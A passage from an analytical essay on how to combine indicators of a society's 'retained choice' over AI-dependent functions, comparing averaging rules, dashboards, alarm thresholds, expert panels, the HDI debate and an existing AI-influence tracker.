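The choice of rule also affects which improvements raise the combined score most. If B raises its skill score from 0.05 to 0.15, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.02, as it would for an equal gain in any other score. Its geometric mean rises by 0.10, compared with 0.01 for raising one of its other scores from 0.9 to 1. A government that wanted a higher geometric mean would therefore work on skills first.

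The minimum gives B the same score as a society that scores 0.05 on every indicator, although B still has elections and suppliers to work with. Measurement error also biases the minimum downward. If all five of A's true scores are 0.60 and each reading has an independent standard error of 0.05, the lowest reading will average about 0.54.

None of the three rules quite fits retained choice, which needs open options, people able to choose among them and a way back. Some substitution makes sense within each part, since a society with few developers might manage if it had plenty of computing power to build its own models. It makes much less sense between parts, because ten suppliers are of little use to a hospital whose staff can't switch between them. One could therefore take an arithmetic mean within each part and a geometric mean across the three. B would then score 0.90 for options, 0.575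 for choosers and 0.05 for the way back, or 0.30 overall. V-Dem's formula is a similar compromise that adds an average to a product.

This grouping also raises skill's weight from a fifth to a third, because skill is the only indicator in its part. Anyone who objects to B's 0.30 could reasonably object to this increase.

### Learn from the Human Development Index

The HDI used an arithmetic mean until 2010, when UNDP (2010) switched to a geometric mean so that poor performance in any dimension would show directly in the result. The index still takes an arithmetic mean of its two education measures, years of schooling among adults and expected years of schooling among children.

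For most purposes the change was small. Benin's three scores for 2023 are 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which give a geometric mean of 0.515 and an arithmetic mean of 0.525. When critics complained that the new formula made Africa look worse, Rodríguez, the report's head of research, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that sub-Saharan Africa's HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula, compared with 64.1% under the old one.

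The trade-offs inside the index changed far more. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would make up for losing one year of life expectancy and leave a country's HDI unchanged. The amount was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised average annual income by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

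This happens because a geometric mean responds to percentage changes. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the bottom of the scale, so a few cents raised its income score by a large percentage. Rodríguez objected to reading such figures as the value of a life. He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, and that the differences show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. That may answer the moral criticism, but a government trying to raise its HDI would still face the same trade-off.

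Society B has the same problem. If its pass rate rose from 43% to 43.6%, its skill score would rise from 0.05 to 0.06. Under the geometric mean, that would fully offset a fall in its state and democracy score from 0.90 to 0.75. Because B is so close to the floor, its result also depends heavily on where the floor is set. Moving the floor from 40% to 42% would cut B's geometric mean from 0.39 to 0.32, and moving it to 43% would cut it to zero. The geometric mean is therefore useful for detecting that something is badly wrong, but it is a poor guide to whether a society in that position is improving.

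### Test the result against other choices

A single ranking doesn't show how many other rankings were defensible. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) proposes that people first agree on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each indicator. A comparison then counts as robust if it holds for all weights within those ranges.

Suppose they agree that every weight should be between 10% and 30%. Society A's score is 0.60 whatever the weights. B's arithmetic mean can be anything from 0.45 to 0.75, so either society could be ahead. B's geometric mean ranges from 0.26 to 0.59, so A is always ahead. The choice of rule therefore matters more here than the choice of weights, and testing only the weights would not show this.

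Builders often report instead that two versions of their index correlate closely, which is weak reassurance. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) compared two versions of the index that the World Bank uses to distribute cheap loans, one with equal weights and one with extra weight on governance. Their correlation was 0.96, but switching versions would have changed the allocations of 31 of the 77 countries by at least 20%, because the loan formula magnifies small differences. He also recalculated the 2010 HDI with a different formula and got a correlation of 0.98, but New Zealand fell from 3rd to 18th and Qatar rose from 38th to 3rd.

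An alarm magnifies small differences in the same way, because a society just below its threshold gets a response while one just above it gets none. So the useful test is how often the decision changes when the weights, limits and rule change.

### Don't count one failure twice

Two indicators that measure the same thing give it double weight. The OECD handbook's example is an index of how ready countries were for online business, which included both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. The two had a correlation of 0.88. But the handbook advises against dropping an indicator because of correlation alone, since correlated indicators may still measure different things.

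In Society B, officials may have lost their skills because they accept whatever the AI system recommends. If so, the scores of 0.25 and 0.05 partly reflect a single failure. Merging them into one indicator of 0.15 would raise B's arithmetic mean from 0.60 to 0.71, and B would look better than A because B's two problems share a cause.

Whether to merge them depends on what the tracker wants to know. The two losses do separate damage, since one means that people aren't deciding today and the other that they couldn't take over tomorrow. An estimate of how bad things are should count both. An estimate of how sure anyone can be that something is wrong should count them as less than two signs. For *n* equally reliable indicators whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent ones is:

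n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five indicators with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair are equivalent to about 1.7 independent indicators. Five bad readings would then be weaker evidence than two from unrelated sources.

Statistical methods that choose weights from the data can make a failure harder to see. The World Bank's governance model gives more weight to sources that agree with one another. Ravallion points out that this makes sense only if all the sources measure the same thing, but the five indicators of retained choice are supposed to measure different things. Such a model might give skill a low weight because skill was falling while the others held steady.

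### Leave out indicators without an agreed direction

Scoring an indicator requires deciding which end of its scale is good. People who fear a single dominant company and people who fear an uncontrollable race disagree about whether having more frontier developers is better.

If fewer developers are better, B's score of 0.90 becomes 0.10 and A's 0.60 becomes 0.40. The arithmetic means are then 0.44 for B and 0.56 for A, so the tie depended partly on the disputed assumption that more developers are better. Averaging the two ways of scoring doesn't help, because any score averaged with its opposite is 0.50, and the indicator would give every society the same result.

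The same dispute applies to the spread of computing power. Without these two indicators, A still scores 0.60, but B's average falls to 0.40. Two-thirds of the apparent strength that hid B's weakness came from these indicators, whose readings may not be strengths. A tracker should publish both indicators beside any index but leave them out of its calculation.

### Weigh the criticism against the attention

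Ravallion calls an index a "mashup" when theory and practice give its builder little or no guidance, so that only the available data limit the choice of indicators and weights. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but it adds goods and services at market prices, and economists have long argued about how to correct those prices. An index of retained choice has no market prices to use as weights. For example, no market sets the value of being able to run a hospital with paper records relative to cleaner elections.

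He mainly objects that such indices hide their trade-offs. One poverty index, for example, implicitly treats avoiding a child's death as equal to fixing a dirt floor, replacing a wood-burning stove and providing a household with a radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. He doubts that users would accept such trade-offs if they saw them. He doesn't reject composite indices altogether, but he thinks producers should state what they are measuring, show the trade-offs and let users change the weights.

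Defenders reply that indices are meant to be simple. Devex, a news organisation that covers international development, argued that critics who call them crude overlook this, and that the HDI helped define human development. UNDP similarly argues that the HDI was meant to redirect attention and start a debate, and that arguments over its contents serve that aim. People downloaded the 2009 report almost half a million times. Retained choice is now about as obscure as human development was in 1990, so a single number might win it attention that five careful readings would not.

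Despite that debate, Ravallion notes, the HDI's three components still had equal weights after 20 years, and he doubts that its creators got them right at the first attempt. He also recalls a cabinet minister whose president had ordered him to raise their country's *Doing Business* ranking. The minister did so with a few legal changes, which he admitted would probably do little for the country's development.

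Attention also helps only if it leads people to the problem. If the headline for Society B is 0.60, reporters will compare it with Society A's 0.60 and miss the failure. An equally short headline can identify it, for example "43% of officials can work without AI, and the service needs 60%". That headline has no hidden weights, and a reader who disagrees knows what to dispute.

### Compare dashboards, alarms and expert judgement

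A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them, so readers can see B's weakness and which part to repair. In the OECD handbook's technology example, Finland has the highest overall score but only 19 out of 100 for patents, which readers can learn only from the separate scores. Ravallion adds that policies act on the separate components. A government that gave the same help to every area with a poor combined score would give some areas help that didn't match what they lacked, such as money where there were no clinics.

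A dashboard still leaves people to combine the scores, each in their own way. B's government could quote its three scores of 0.90, while its opponents quote the 0.05. Because the dashboard sets no official minimum, a low score doesn't require anyone to act.

An alarm rule fixes that in advance by requiring a response when any indicator crosses its threshold. Conservationists have used such a rule for decades in the Red List of threatened species, which counts a species as threatened if it meets any one of five criteria. A species with fewer than 50 mature individuals is critically endangered, however large its range. With a threshold of 0.30 on every indicator, B would set off two alarms and A would set off none.

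The rule would miss an even decline across a society's indicators. If all of A's scores fell from 0.60 to 0.35, the rule would trigger no alarm, though an ordinary average would fall by more than 40%. A tracker therefore needs a second rule, such as an alarm when three or more indicators fall by at least 0.10 within two years.

More indicators also mean more false alarms. If each of five independent alarms has a 5% chance of sounding wrongly in a year, at least one will do so in about 23% of years. To bring the combined chance back to about 5%, each alarm can have only a 1% chance. With a standard error of 0.05, a reading would then have to fall about 0.12 below normal to trigger an alarm, instead of 0.08, so real declines would take longer to detect.

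Structured expert judgement can address questions that no formula handles, such as whether two bad readings share a cause. The organisers give a panel the same evidence and a precise question, for example how likely Society B is to replace its main AI system within a year without interrupting essential services. The experts answer privately, read one another's reasons without names attached, and answer again. Some versions, following the mathematician Roger Cooke, also ask questions whose answers the organisers know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Here, the experts could be weighted by how well they predict the results of the next drill.

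Suppose five experts put the chance at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 21%, but it is most useful to find out why one expert said 60%. That expert may have misread the question, or may be the only one who knows that the supplier's contract includes a year of help with the handover.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. The World Bank and the African Development Bank each have their own staff rate African governments on the same questionnaire. Ravallion reports that the correlation between their governance ratings rose from 0.67 for 2005 to 0.87 for 2009. He doesn't treat the two sets of ratings as independent, so part of the rise may have come from each bank's staff learning what the other's thought.

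| Method | What it shows for B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic index | Nothing wrong | Hides the failure |
| Dashboard | Three strong readings and two weak ones | Obliges nobody to act |
| Alarm on any indicator | Two alarms | Misses an even decline, and sounds falsely more often as indicators are added |
| Expert panel | A probability with reasons | Slow, and experts may share the same mistakes |

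The three alternatives work best in sequence. The dashboard is published regularly, somebody must look into any alarm, and a panel then advises whether the loss is real and what to do. The European Commission has handled economic risks roughly this way since 2012. It compares each member state's figures for debt, trade and other measures with published thresholds. Crossing a threshold may lead to an in-depth review but brings no automatic penalty.

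### Decide who sets the thresholds

Setting a threshold requires estimating the point at which a society would lose the ability to change course, and deciding how much risk of reaching that point is acceptable. People who run hospitals, tax offices and elections can help with the estimate. The acceptable risk is a political choice, so a legislature should make it, or at least approve it in public. Ravallion quotes a warning that weights can "conceal the resolution of what is at heart a political problem", and the same applies to thresholds.

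Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum human presence that would differ between domains, depending on what each needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the make-up of decision-making groups to the AI risks it already measures, such as reliability and security. A standards body is well placed to write definitions that stay the same from year to year. But because voters can't remove such a body, it would be a poor choice to decide how much risk the public should bear.

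The evidence for a threshold is much better for some indicators than for others:

| Indicator | Evidence for a threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without AI | Drills that compare the time needed to restore a service with the time the public can go without it | Good, where offices run long drills |
| Decisions that people still settle | Planted errors that nobody catches, compared with the number that appeals put right | Fair |
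| State and democracy | Past cases in which voters or courts could no longer check a government | Fair for elections, poor for control of AI |
| Computing power | Suppliers' notice periods compared with the time a customer needs to move | Fair for single customers, poor for a whole society |
| Frontier developers | None until people agree on the direction | None |

A tracker could start with firm thresholds for the first two indicators and mark the others as provisional. The organisations it measures should supply evidence but not set the thresholds, since a ministry with 62 skilled officials will tend to argue that 60 is enough. Whoever sets a threshold should publish it before the data are collected. If they later change it, they should report for a year whether the old one would have triggered a warning.

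### Judge an existing tracker

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society and shows them on one page with recent news. It chooses indicators based on the theory of gradual disempowerment, not just on what data are available. It presents the key indicators in separate panels, so an average can't hide a bad reading.

It does less well on direction, because indicators of AI's influence cover only the start of that process. If AI did 80% of the office work in both Society A and Society B, the influence reading would be the same for both, even though only A could take the work back.

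Its introduction also doesn't state what reading would be too high or who should respond, so it reports readings without warning when one calls for action. The news feed may be a poor substitute for that warning. A dramatic week can make the trend look worse when no indicator has moved, while the retirement of the last officials who can work without AI is unlikely to make the news.

The most useful addition to each panel would be a second figure showing how long people would need to take that function back, with the date somebody last tested this. If nobody has, the panel could show "never tested", which would be more informative than a precise figure for AI's share of the work.
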